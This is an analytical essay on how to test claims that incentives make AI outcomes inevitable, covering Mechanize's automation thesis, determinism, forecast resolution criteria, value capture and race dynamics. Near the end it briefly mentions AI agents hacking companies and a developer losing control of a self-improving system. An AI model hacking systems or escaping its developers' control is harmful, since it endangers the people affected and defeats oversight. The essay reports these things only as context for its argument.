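# How to test claims that market incentives make an AI outcome inevitable

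## What the argument says and who makes it

People make an inevitability argument when they claim that an outcome is certain because several incentives all favour it. An incentive is anything that makes a choice more attractive to a person, firm or government. Such arguments are common in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). People say that all chatbots will carry advertising because advertisers will pay for the space and investors want the revenue. They also say that no AI developer will hold back a risky system because a rival would release one anyway, and that machines will end up doing all paid work because they will cost less than people. These predictions rely on aligned incentives, which are separate rewards or pressures that push the same actors towards the same choice. They also rely on market competition. Firms compete for the same customers, investors and staff, so it is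 expensive for one firm to ignore what the others do.

The clearest recent statement of the argument comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) ask whether their company should build AI agents that take over entire jobs or tools that help workers do them. They argue that this is a false choice because somebody will build the agents regardless.

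They start from what they call the tech tree. Each invention depends on earlier ones, nobody designed the order, and new technologies appear soon after their prerequisites exist. Most of their evidence is older and concerns simultaneous inventions and similarities between distant civilisations. They also infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Next they argue that societies can refuse a technology only if it has a good substitute or its benefits come slowly, and they explain nuclear power and human cloning this way. In their view, AI offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nobody can refuse. They reason that a machine can in principle do any task, so a nation that declines to adopt AI will fall far behind.

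The remaining choice is between agents and tools, which they illustrate with the example of cleaning a room. A cleaner with a better vacuum is still needed in the room, but a thousand robots that do the whole job can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. Barnett and colleagues think the same holds for virtually every job. They expect companies that see this to do well and others to struggle or have to adapt. In their view, full automation will come, and bans will "only delay the inevitable".

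Barnett and colleagues hedge more than their title suggests. They claim that humanity will develop "roughly" the same technologies in "roughly" the same order, and that all this holds "to a first approximation". On labour, they write that AIs that fully replace people "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable". If these AIs are only likely to be more competitive, their adoption is only likely too. They may mean that somebody is bound to succeed given enough time, but that is a different claim and doesn't specify when.

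### The general form and its missing premises

Take out the references to AI and the argument looks like this:

1. Several incentives favour X.
2. Actors respond to incentives.
3. Rivals punish those who do not, by taking their customers, investors or influence.
4. Therefore X is certain.

The first three lines are often true, so there is little point in disputing that firms seek profit. The fourth line follows from them only with four more premises, which people who argue this way usually leave out.

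The argument requires that X be feasible. Any firm would profit from selling a perpetual-motion machine, but none does because none can be built. The Mechanize essay relies largely on the words "in principle" to establish feasibility, and gives no account of when a machine will be able to do each task or at what cost.

The argument also requires the same actors to face all the incentives. A list of profit, investor pressure, customer demand and national rivalry can overstate the pressure on any one of them. If the profit goes to a firm and the military advantage to a government, neither has all four reasons to act. Barnett and colleagues refer sometimes to companies that will struggle and sometimes to nations that will fall behind. A government that fears falling behind also has voters who fear for their jobs, so it may choose differently from a company.

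Lawsuits, regulation, a damaged reputation, the cost of the change and customers who dislike the result are incentives against the change, and any list of incentives that omits them will look one-sided. Barnett and colleagues do address this problem, arguing that resistance fails against a large enough advantage. But their conclusion then depends on how large the advantage is, which they don't measure.

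Finally, the argument holds only if one course beats all the others. Two firms that both want profit can earn it differently, one from subscriptions and the other from advertisements. Barnett and colleagues write that there is "often only one efficient method" of solving a society's problems, and compare this with evolution, which gave vertebrates and octopuses similar eyes. Luke Drago, a technology founder, disagrees in *Technocalvinism*, his section-by-section reply. He notes that humans have two eyes and spiders have eight, and that millions of species stay competitive by different strategies.

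Suppose a reader gives each of the seven premises, three stated and four unstated, a 90 percent chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9 to the power of 7, or about 48 percent. They are probably not independent, because whatever makes X very profitable may also weaken the opposition to it. Depending on how the premises are related, the chance could be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent, which is short of certainty even at the top of the range. If any premise is false, the argument no longer supports the prediction, though X may still happen for some other reason.

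### Technological determinism

Many inevitability arguments borrow from an older idea, technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of forecasts about AI's risks, defines the strong form as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates how society changes. It faults this view for understating the role of institutions and interests. Scholars usually distinguish hard determinism from soft. According to Paragas and Lin's *Organizing and reframing technological determinism* (2016), hard determinists treat technology as a sufficient or necessary condition of social change, while soft determinists treat it as one key factor that may contribute to it.

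Someone can believe that competition makes an outcome certain without believing that technology develops according to its own logic. Barnett and colleagues believe both, and write of "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives". The distinction matters because a parliament can change an incentive with a tax or a liability rule, but not the order in which inventions depend on each other, such as the telescope's dependence on the lens.

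The best-known modern defence of determinism is a cautious one, the economist Robert Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). Heilbroner began with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists. He split this into two questions: whether technology advances in a fixed order, and whether a given technology imposes a given kind of society.

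Heilbroner thought that technologies do develop in a set order. He noted that inventors often reach the same result at about the same time, and that technology makes no sudden leaps; nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, for example. He also guessed that many scientists would venture general predictions about technology 25 or even 50 years ahead. He thought two constraints explained the order, knowledge and practical skill. A steam engine needs somebody who can cast large iron cylinders accurately, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great difficulty fitting the piston to the cylinder. Heilbroner said plainly that none of this was proof.

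He was more cautious about the second question. A factory needs workers who come to one place at set hours, and managers to supervise them. But the Soviet Union had much the same kind of machinery as older capitalist economies and called itself socialist. He settled for "soft determinism", a term from the philosopher William James.

Heilbroner's reservations bear directly on incentives. Interchangeable parts were invented in France and then independently in England, but didn't catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in the United States, where the government backed them, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. The invention's success therefore varied with the rewards. Heilbroner also limited his fixed sequence to societies "interested in originating and applying such a technology". Barnett and colleagues, writing 58 years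 later, use the same evidence of simultaneous invention but conclude that the sequence will hold "regardless of what choices we make now".

Heilbroner also argued that determinism is persuasive because, in a market system, profit largely governs which inventions spread, and the people affected experience the result as an impersonal force. He tied this to a period when "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". If he was right, some outcomes look inevitable only because institutions are weak, and stronger ones could change them.

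He later moved further towards the soft version, in which technology and society act on each other, in a chapter for Smith's *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection of essays on determinism. Other contributors tried to work out where determinism holds. According to The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the collection, Thomas Hughes argued that social pressures shape a technical system while it is young, but that a mature system gathers momentum and becomes hard to redirect. Thomas Misa argued that determinist claims belong to large-scale history and fail in close-up studies. It seems safer, then, to predict that industrial societies will use a lot of electricity than to predict what one power company will build.

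### How views of history shape the AI debate

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) of Georgetown University think the dispute over AI's future is mostly about history, though the people in it often present it as technical. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who don't. Strong transformationalists are certain that AI will remake society, and weak ones think it probable. The two camps disagree on three questions that knowing how today's systems work does not settle: whether a machine can be intelligent, and whether anyone could tell; how far ahead it makes sense to predict; and whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or stall.

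Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, announced in 1983 that a technological "singularity" was coming, a point at which machine intelligence would transform human life, although the process could not yet be predicted. Ten years later Vinge added competition as a cause, arguing that the prize would be so large that people would stop at nothing to be first. Fisher and Severini find a similar mixture of technological and human causes in *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Suleyman sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes explains it by demand, production costs and the incentives of chief executives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful in 2009, naming two conditions: current trends have to continue, and superintelligence (a machine intellect far beyond the human one) has to be feasible.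 Bostrom thought both were likely but not guaranteed.

Fisher and Severini closely read selected authors, so they cannot say how many people hold each view, or why. I don't fully agree with them that all three questions are beyond scientific proof.

In 2005, the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption and expected use to settle at around 72 percent. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 percent and still rising. A belief about history can therefore fail a test once someone expresses it as a number. This doesn't undermine Fisher and Severini's main point that anyone who calls AI's course certain is making a historical claim and needs historical evidence for it.

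### Who makes the argument, and what they gain

The claim turns up far beyond AI companies. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, describes advocates who tell businesses that they will fall behind without AI, teachers that their students will be uncompetitive, and governments that China and Russia are already investing in AI weapons. People who fear AI also talk this way. The historian G. Pascal Zachary (2026) gives the example of the American senator Bernie Sanders in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, published in Technology and Society. Zachary recounts that Sanders, in a video of October 2025, presented AI as a force acting on society from outside, but also insisted that a shorter working week and higher taxes on the wealthy could avert the worst.

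Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote an essay in January 2026 that treated the technology as inevitable but held that much still depends on how people handle it. He wrote of "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and Quartz took the essay to mean that the potential rewards are too great for any competitor to be trusted to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

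Some people use the argument to excuse speeding up AI development. If others will build the technology anyway, the builder seems to carry no blame, which is why Drago named this attitude after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who is saved. Barnett and colleagues do not rely on that excuse alone. They also argue that full automation is desirable because it would bring abundance and new medical cures. That claim has to be judged on its own merits, because the inevitability of an outcome is not a reason to bring it about sooner.

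People also use the argument to dismiss regulation, on the grounds that a ban can "only delay" an outcome. Yet a delay of twenty years would matter a great deal to a fifty-year-old worker, or to a legislature that has to rebuild a tax system. Critics can also assume inevitability. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a work on research into search and information retrieval, describes a strand of computing that accepts AI's inevitability and so tries only to moderate or delay the harm.

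Mechanize also uses the argument to recruit. Its essay ends with an invitation to "help accelerate the inevitable" and a notice that the company is hiring software engineers. Drago objects that an inevitable cause would need no help, and recalls that Marx called revolution a law of history while writing a pamphlet to start one. The objection only partly succeeds, because a person can consistently believe that something is coming and want it sooner. Recruiting people to accelerate an outcome does imply, however, that effort changes the timing, which is one of the things that regulators and workers care about most.

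Belief in inevitability can also help bring the outcome about. Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Zachary gives the atomic bomb as an older example. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of atomic bombs and to German interest in uranium. The United States went on to build the bomb because it feared Germany would build one first, though it turned out that Germany never mounted a sustained effort.

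It therefore makes sense to ask who is making the argument. Eisikovits points out that AI companies profit from adoption and so have an interest in seeming unstoppable. People with such an interest tend to pick favourable cases and leave out awkward ones, so their unsupported claims deserve less trust, and a reader should look hardest at the premises they left unstated. But a motive does not make a premise false. Whether Barnett and colleagues are right about the economics of cleaning robots does not depend on whether they are hiring, and people who bet their careers on a technology may know things about it that outsiders don't. Their critics have interests too. Drago co-founded a company and urges talented engineers to build AI that assists workers, while Fisher and Severini, who work in a university, want more scholars of history and philosophy in the debate.

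## Stating the claim so that it can fail

Nobody can check an inevitability argument until its conclusion is precise enough that some possible event would prove it wrong. In a class published by Edge (2015), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, complained that high-status pundits appear to make risky predictions but give no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study of past forecasts made at least ten years ahead, found that many were too imprecise to judge.

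### From a loose sentence to a testable one

"AI assistants will carry advertising" is a typical loose claim. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, calls this sort of statement "vague poetry" and follows it with the literal terms of a bet. To make a loose claim that specific, a tester has to name the actors, the act, the place, the date, the share of the market and the evidence that will decide the result. The claim about advertising might become "By 31 December 2028, at least four of the six AI assistants with the most users in the United States will show paid advertisements to people who use them free of charge, according to the companies' own help pages." Someone who holds the original view may object that they meant something else, which is useful because they then have to say which part is wrong and what should replace it.

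The evidence needs resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast public events. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* require writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source, settle borderline cases beforehand and have a fallback in case the source disappears. In the advertising example, a borderline case would be a shopping link that earns the assistant's owner a commission.

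Metaculus also uses a test that it credits to Tetlock, in which a question is too vague if even someone who could see the future would hesitate over the answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, so Metaculus suggests asking several narrower questions, such as whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies before 2050. In a separate checklist, Metaculus warns against a headline that makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria beneath it. The Mechanize essay would fail that check because its title is certain while its text is hedged.

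The act a claim predicts often causes the most trouble, because building a technology and using it are different events. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers were 69 years apart, but one possibility they raise is that people took the occupation question to be about adoption despite the instruction. The dates are now outdated, but the gap shows how far a small change of wording can move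 a forecast.

Even careful criteria can be ambiguous, leaving the answer open, or misaligned, giving a clear answer to the wrong question (Gil, 2021, *Types of specification problems in forecasting*). Gil's example of ambiguity is a 2016 bet that a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. When the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly sells" or as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide. The example of misalignment is a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it, so the official answer was no.

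A recent bet on economic growth has unusually thorough criteria. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that AI would soon make the American economy grow explosively. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. Growth is measured from the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession does not count. The terms also name the official data series, use a later official estimate to settle close calls, provide for an arbiter, and count only human beings as population. Moll's side staked four dollars for every dollar from MacAskill's side, so the bet is attractive to MacAskill's side only if they put their chance of winning above 20 percent.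 But the criteria do not involve AI, so a boom with some other cause would also win the bet. In Gil's terms, this makes the criteria slightly misaligned with the title.

No wording can guarantee that a claim will be resolvable. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 8 percent of Metaculus questions are annulled. They also had an expert check 100 questions written by AI agents. Three had to be annulled because the data were unavailable, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

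### At least one, most or all

The share of the market that a claim covers affects its odds of being true more than people expect. An existence claim is that at least one firm will do something, a majority claim is that most of the market will, and a universal claim is that every firm will.

Suppose six firms each adopt a practice with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that none adopts is 0.2 to the power of 6, or 0.000064, so at least one adopts with probability above 0.999. The chance that all six adopt is 0.8 to the power of 6, or about 0.26. The same incentive, acting equally strongly on every firm, makes the existence claim (at least one firm adopts) nearly certain and the universal claim (every firm adopts) unlikely. For the universal claim to be 90 percent likely, each firm would have to adopt with probability of about 0.983.

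Real firms imitate each other, which raises the chance that all six adopt. The table shows what happens if they sometimes all follow one leader, who adopts with probability 0.8, and otherwise decide independently.

| How often all six follow the leader | At least one adopts | At least four adopt | All six adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Half the time | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
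| Always | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The existence claim becomes less probable further down the table because firms here copy a leader who declines as well as one who adopts. If they copied only adopters, its probability would stay at 0.9999 and the probabilities of the other two claims would rise.

An existence claim can be nearly certain even when the incentive is weak. If twenty firms each have an independent 20 percent chance of adopting, the probability that at least one does is 0.99. Somebody who predicts that "someone will build it" has therefore said little about what a typical firm will do. A majority claim is ambiguous, because "most of the market" can mean most firms or most users. If six firms each have an independent 80 percent chance of adopting, the probability that most firms adopt is 0.90. But if one of them has 60 percent of the users, its decision alone determines whether the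 firms that adopt serve most users, so that probability is 0.80.

One holdout refutes a universal claim, but no observation can refute an existence claim that has no limits of place or time, a point the philosopher Karl Popper made about scientific statements. For example, failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that there are none elsewhere (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). The main prediction in the Mechanize essay is an existence claim of this kind, because it is about agents that somebody, somewhere, will create at some time. Later, Barnett and colleagues predict the automation of "virtually all human jobs", which is close to a universal claim and needs much more evidence.

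### Eventually, or by a date

The word "eventually" makes a prediction much safer to make. If an event has a 3 percent chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens is 26 percent within 10 years, 78 percent within 50 years and 95 percent within a century. Given unlimited time, the chance approaches 100 percent, as it would if the yearly chance were 1 percent or 30 percent. So "it will happen eventually" fits almost any speed, but people who have to plan want to know the speed. The prediction is also not always safe. If the yearly chance starts at 3 percent and halves every year, perhaps because laws get stricter or a substitute improves, the chance that the event ever happens stays below 6 percent.

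Nobody can score a claim without a date, because an undated forecast that hasn't come true may still do so later. A forecaster who knows very little can therefore avoid the misses that come with giving dates by saying "eventually."

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that asked separately whether artificial general intelligence will arrive and when. In April and May 2026, it asked a panel of experts for the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The survey defined it as a system on sale that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Assuming it does happen, the median year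 was 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), rather than the even odds that the year alone might suggest.

Delay matters even to someone convinced that the end point is fixed. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize essay by a self-described technodeterminist, compares how countries left the British Empire. The empire could not have lasted, but Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while in India millions lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. The reply also argues that delay can do harm, since if self-driving cars save lives, people will die because of campaigns to stop the cars. Barnett and colleagues need dates as much as their critics do, because the medical cures they hope for can help people alive today only if automation arrives within those people's lifetimes.

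"It cannot be prevented" doesn't imply "it will probably happen", or vice versa. Saying that an outcome cannot be prevented rules out every law or agreement that anyone might try, while saying that it will probably happen only takes into account what people are likely to try. A product may be almost sure to reach the market because no legislature cares to stop it, even though a simple ban would be enough. And a technology that no government could suppress may never appear because it turns out not to work.

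Barnett made the weaker claim in 2023, when he expected AI to speed up growth drastically "unless we coordinate to deliberately slow AI-driven growth", in a passage quoted in Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*. By 2025 Barnett and two co-authors accepted that resistance might delay such a technology, but not that it could stop it. Testing this stronger claim requires a conditional forecast. For example, one could forecast that if the United States, China and the European Union all ban a product by 2030, somebody will still be selling it in 2040. If the three don't all ban it by 2030, the claim remains untested.

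### Whether the Mechanize thesis can fail

Barnett and colleagues qualify their thesis in ways that are individually reasonable. They put no limit on how long a ban might delay a technology, so a ban that held for two hundred years would be consistent with the thesis. They discount human cloning as a counterexample partly because it has been feasible for only about one human generation, but they do not say how long the world would have to go without it for it to count against the thesis. They also do not say how large a "quick, overwhelming" advantage has to be.

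Together, these qualifications let them weigh similar evidence differently. American efforts to restrict strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s, and they count this in favour of their thesis. Restraint over cloning has lasted a generation, but they think we can learn "relatively little" from it. Treating the two cases differently is fair only if encryption offered a quick advantage and cloning does not.

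Drago objects that the thesis narrows partway through the essay. At first, technologies in general "emerge almost spontaneously" once the conditions are right, but later only those with a decisive advantage are sure to come. His example is the wheel, which the Aztecs put on toys but did not use for transport. A defender could answer that wheeled vehicles eventually reached Mexico, but Drago replies that allowing enough time makes the thesis unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible evidence could count against it. His sharpest objection is that Barnett and colleagues judge a technology's usefulness by whether and when people developed it, so no case can count against them. On this reading, they would conclude that a technology lacked a decisive advantage if people could have developed it and did not, or if it came ahead of its time, as the Moon landings did.

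In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published seven weeks after the essay, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, for a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact". They wrote that a theory about future superintelligence is functionally unfalsifiable if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. By that rule, the thesis of their own essay should make predictions that anyone could check before full automation arrives, but the essay gives none with a date.

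All three have given dates elsewhere. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven AI milestones would occur by the start of 2026. The milestones included high scores on mathematics and programming tests and a robot that reliably washes dishes. Both conceded in 2023. Barnett has also bet Caplan, at one dollar against four, that gross world product will exceed its previous peak by 30 percent in a single year by the start of 2043. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. That was less than six months before the essay appeared with no dates in it.

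The best reply to Drago is that a narrower thesis is testable if somebody measures a technology's advantage before knowing the outcome. Barnett and colleagues could define an "overwhelming" advantage as, for example, halving the cost of a product within five years of adoption, with no substitute at a similar price. A neutral researcher would then record which past technologies qualify, using only documents from when each one first became feasible, and only afterwards look up what happened to them. If the world went without a qualifying technology for, say, thirty years, the thesis would have failed. If no society held one back for that long, the thesis would have survived a test it could have failed, and Drago's charge would no longer apply.

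This is hard to do for technologies that were restrained early, because nobody collected the data. For example, there are no figures for what human cloning would have added to an economy, and estimates from the time come largely from enthusiasts and opponents. It is easier for AI because agents are already on sale. A researcher could compare agents working alone with people using AI tools, job by job, and record now which jobs meet the threshold.

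### Three dated versions of one sentence

The sentence to rewrite is "autonomous agents that fully substitute for human labor will inevitably be created". The versions below replace "inevitably" with a probability, because the word adds no observable event. "Fully substitute" will mean that agents do every task of a job, with no person helping or checking, for no more than a worker would cost. To keep the criteria manageable, the versions cover only mainly non-physical occupations. They share a deadline of 31 December 2045, close to Erdil's median for remote work.

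1. Existence claim: at least one company, anywhere in the world, sells agents that can fully substitute for people in every mainly non-physical occupation. A majority of an expert panel, chosen in advance, decides.
2. Majority claim: the first claim holds, and agents have taken over most of this work in the United States. Official statistics must show that people work less than half as many paid hours in these occupations as in 2025, while real output per person is higher than in 2025. The panel must also find that agents account for most of the drop.
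3. Universal claim: the second claim holds, and agents have taken over practically all of this work in every country that belonged in 2025 to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The tests are the same, except that hours must be below 5 percent of their 2025 level in each country.

The condition about output excludes cases where a depression reduced working hours, and the panel's finding excludes cases where employers moved the work abroad. Each claim includes the one before it, so the third can't be more likely than the first. If France kept a tenth of its office work for people, the third claim would be false, but the first two could still be true.

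Proponents can add manual occupations such as cleaning and construction, which makes every version stronger, or propose a year later than 2045. The original sentence is only about creation, so it commits Barnett and colleagues to something like the first claim, but their prediction about virtually all human jobs is closer to the third.

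## Checking that the incentives exist and who feels them

A dated claim still needs reasons behind it, and an inevitability argument offers a list of incentives. Every item on the list is a factual claim about what somebody stands to gain, so a tester can check it by asking five questions:

1. Who gains? The gain has to go to the person, firm or government that makes the choice.
2. How much of it do they keep? Customers and imitators may end up with most of it.
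3. When does it arrive?
4. What does it cost them, including any risk they would bear themselves?
5. What pushes the other way? The usual omissions are liability, reputation, staff, customers and regulators.

The answers should rest on something a sceptic could look up, such as accounts, prices, contracts or resignations.

### The value a firm can keep

A technology's value to society is the total benefit everyone gets from it. A profit-seeking firm responds only to the part it can capture as income.

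Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, compared how much users benefit from AI assistants with how much companies earn from them. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They calculated that the average user would want $124.50. Across all American users, that implies a consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay, of about $172 billion a year. Consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for these tools in 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a newer estimate of the American surplus, $183 billion as of July 2026. The offers were hypothetical and the revenue figure leaves out sales to businesses, so the true gap could be quite different.

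No developer could collect most of that surplus by raising its prices. Half of the users would have given up the tools for about $11, so a minority who valued them very highly accounts for most of the total. The average respondent also used 2.6 products, and the survey asked about losing all of them at once. Losing one would matter much less to someone who could switch to another.

Innovators have usually kept little of the value they create. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, studied American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that producers captured a "minuscule fraction" of the social returns from new technology. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the figure at about 2.2 percent. Innovators kept about 7 percent of the benefit at first, and those profits then shrank by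 about 20 percent a year as patents expired and competitors caught up. The share varies by industry. A drug company with a strong patent may keep a large share, while better weather forecasting mostly benefits the public because the knowledge is free to use.

Investors can badly misjudge how much a firm will keep of the value it creates. Nordhaus calculated that if internet-era firms had kept 90 percent of that value, their shares should have gained about $6 trillion, close to the actual gain between 1995 and 2000. If they had kept only the historical share, the gain should have been about $400 billion. The data end in 2001, before Google and Facebook became dominant, so I would not assume that today's technology firms keep as little.

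A small share of the benefit can still be a strong incentive. If automation were worth $1 trillion a year and its developers kept 2.2 percent, they would earn $22 billion a year, which would justify a lot of spending. Testing the incentive requires comparing what developers would earn with what it would cost them to earn it, and a large estimate of the benefit to society is not enough to make that comparison.

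Investors value gains less the later they arrive. If they require a return of 15 percent a year, they would pay about $25 million today for $100 million in ten years, but only about $6 million for the same amount in twenty. Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work was twenty years. A company that pursues full automation therefore needs products that sell in the meantime, and those may be tools that assist workers.

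### Costs and opposing incentives

A choice is more attractive to the person making it when other people bear some of its costs. Suppose that releasing a system has a 5 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and that its developer is worth $10 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. If the release would earn $1 billion, the developer would expect to profit even though society would expect a loss. Checking who bears the costs can therefore strengthen an inevitability argument as well as weaken it.

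Liability law pushes the other way by making developers pay for more of the harm they cause. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Lawfare, 2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson expect that without political pressure to race, developers would take time to test their systems, "if only to avoid liability". Reputation and customers can have the same effect. Arbel and Tokson note that users care about reliability and cost as well as raw ability, so a slower developer may still find buyers.

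Staff can also object. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). So people inside competing firms want the option of slowing down. It is less clear how much pressure this puts on their employers, because signing takes little effort and the signatories asked the government to act. Large numbers of resignations would be better evidence of that pressure.

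Regulation can encourage or discourage restraint. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), American state lawmakers called recent cases of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot to us all". But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an antitrust investigation may keep developers from working together on safety, even when doing so would clearly help.

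Researchers can also check whether an alleged pressure has the expected effect. If investors punish every slowdown, a developer's shares should fall when it announces one. Citing Reuters, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading after it announced a training delay and a waiting period for new models. One morning's trading proves little, because investors may have been reacting to something else or expected worse. But the rise fits poorly with the claim that investors always demand speed.

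The same incentive can also affect a leader and a follower differently. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. A leader has a position to protect, while a firm in third place may see speed as its only chance. An argument is therefore incomplete if it assumes that competition affects every firm equally.

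### People racing and situations that reward racing

National and commercial rivalry is the incentive people cite most often in arguments about AI. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers described earlier, thinks people who cite it are often confusing behaviour with incentives. People may be building AI as fast as they can, but that doesn't mean going fast is in their interest.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines champions playing hard at chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Her main image is several cities each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't learn what is inside its own horse by watching other cities haul in theirs.

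Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on agreements with rivals they presume won't change course. Both justifications hold only if the situation actually rewards speed. In an earlier essay, published in Time in 2023, she listed factors that decide whether it does, including how much safety a slower pace adds, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how rivals respond when one party speeds up.

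In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that no country gained lasting dominance from electricity, cars or computers. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford got rich, but all developed countries now have all three technologies. He considers nuclear weapons a real race because a country either had them or didn't, and being first helped the United States win a war. AI might be another if a system could improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months became overwhelming. Otherwise, he compares AI to the stealth bomber, where the country in second place has slightly worse planes.

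These cases are stronger evidence against a race between nations than against one between companies, since Edison and Ford did profit from their early positions. In the Mechanize argument, Barnett and colleagues say that a nation which refuses AI will fall behind, and the spread of electricity to every developed country fits that well. But Alexander's examples weaken the further claim that a nation must be first.

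Arbel and Tokson apply similar reasoning to the supposed race between the United States and China. They argue that it has no finish line, because military and economic competition would continue after either country reached any given level of AI. They also argue that knowledge spreads, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its rivals too. OpenAI didn't explain its methods when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Finally, they see little sign that users get locked in to one AI product, and without lock-in an early lead would secure less profit.

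Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the advantage rests on factories and on skills that are hard to copy. They expect a lead in self-improving AI to be temporary, because diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity would let competitors catch up. That expectation is now the weakest part of their case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors.

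If so, AI may be moving towards the exception that both essays allow for. A sudden jump in ability would make coming first most valuable, but Alexander argues that it would also leave no time to find and fix faults, so the winner would probably lose control of its own system.

### Two games between two developers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect each other, can be used to distinguish precisely between racing and being rewarded for racing. Suppose two developers each decide whether to race or wait, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are their payoffs, in any unit of profit.

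| What they do | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races and the other waits | 4 to the racer, 0 to the other | 2 to the racer, 0 to the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

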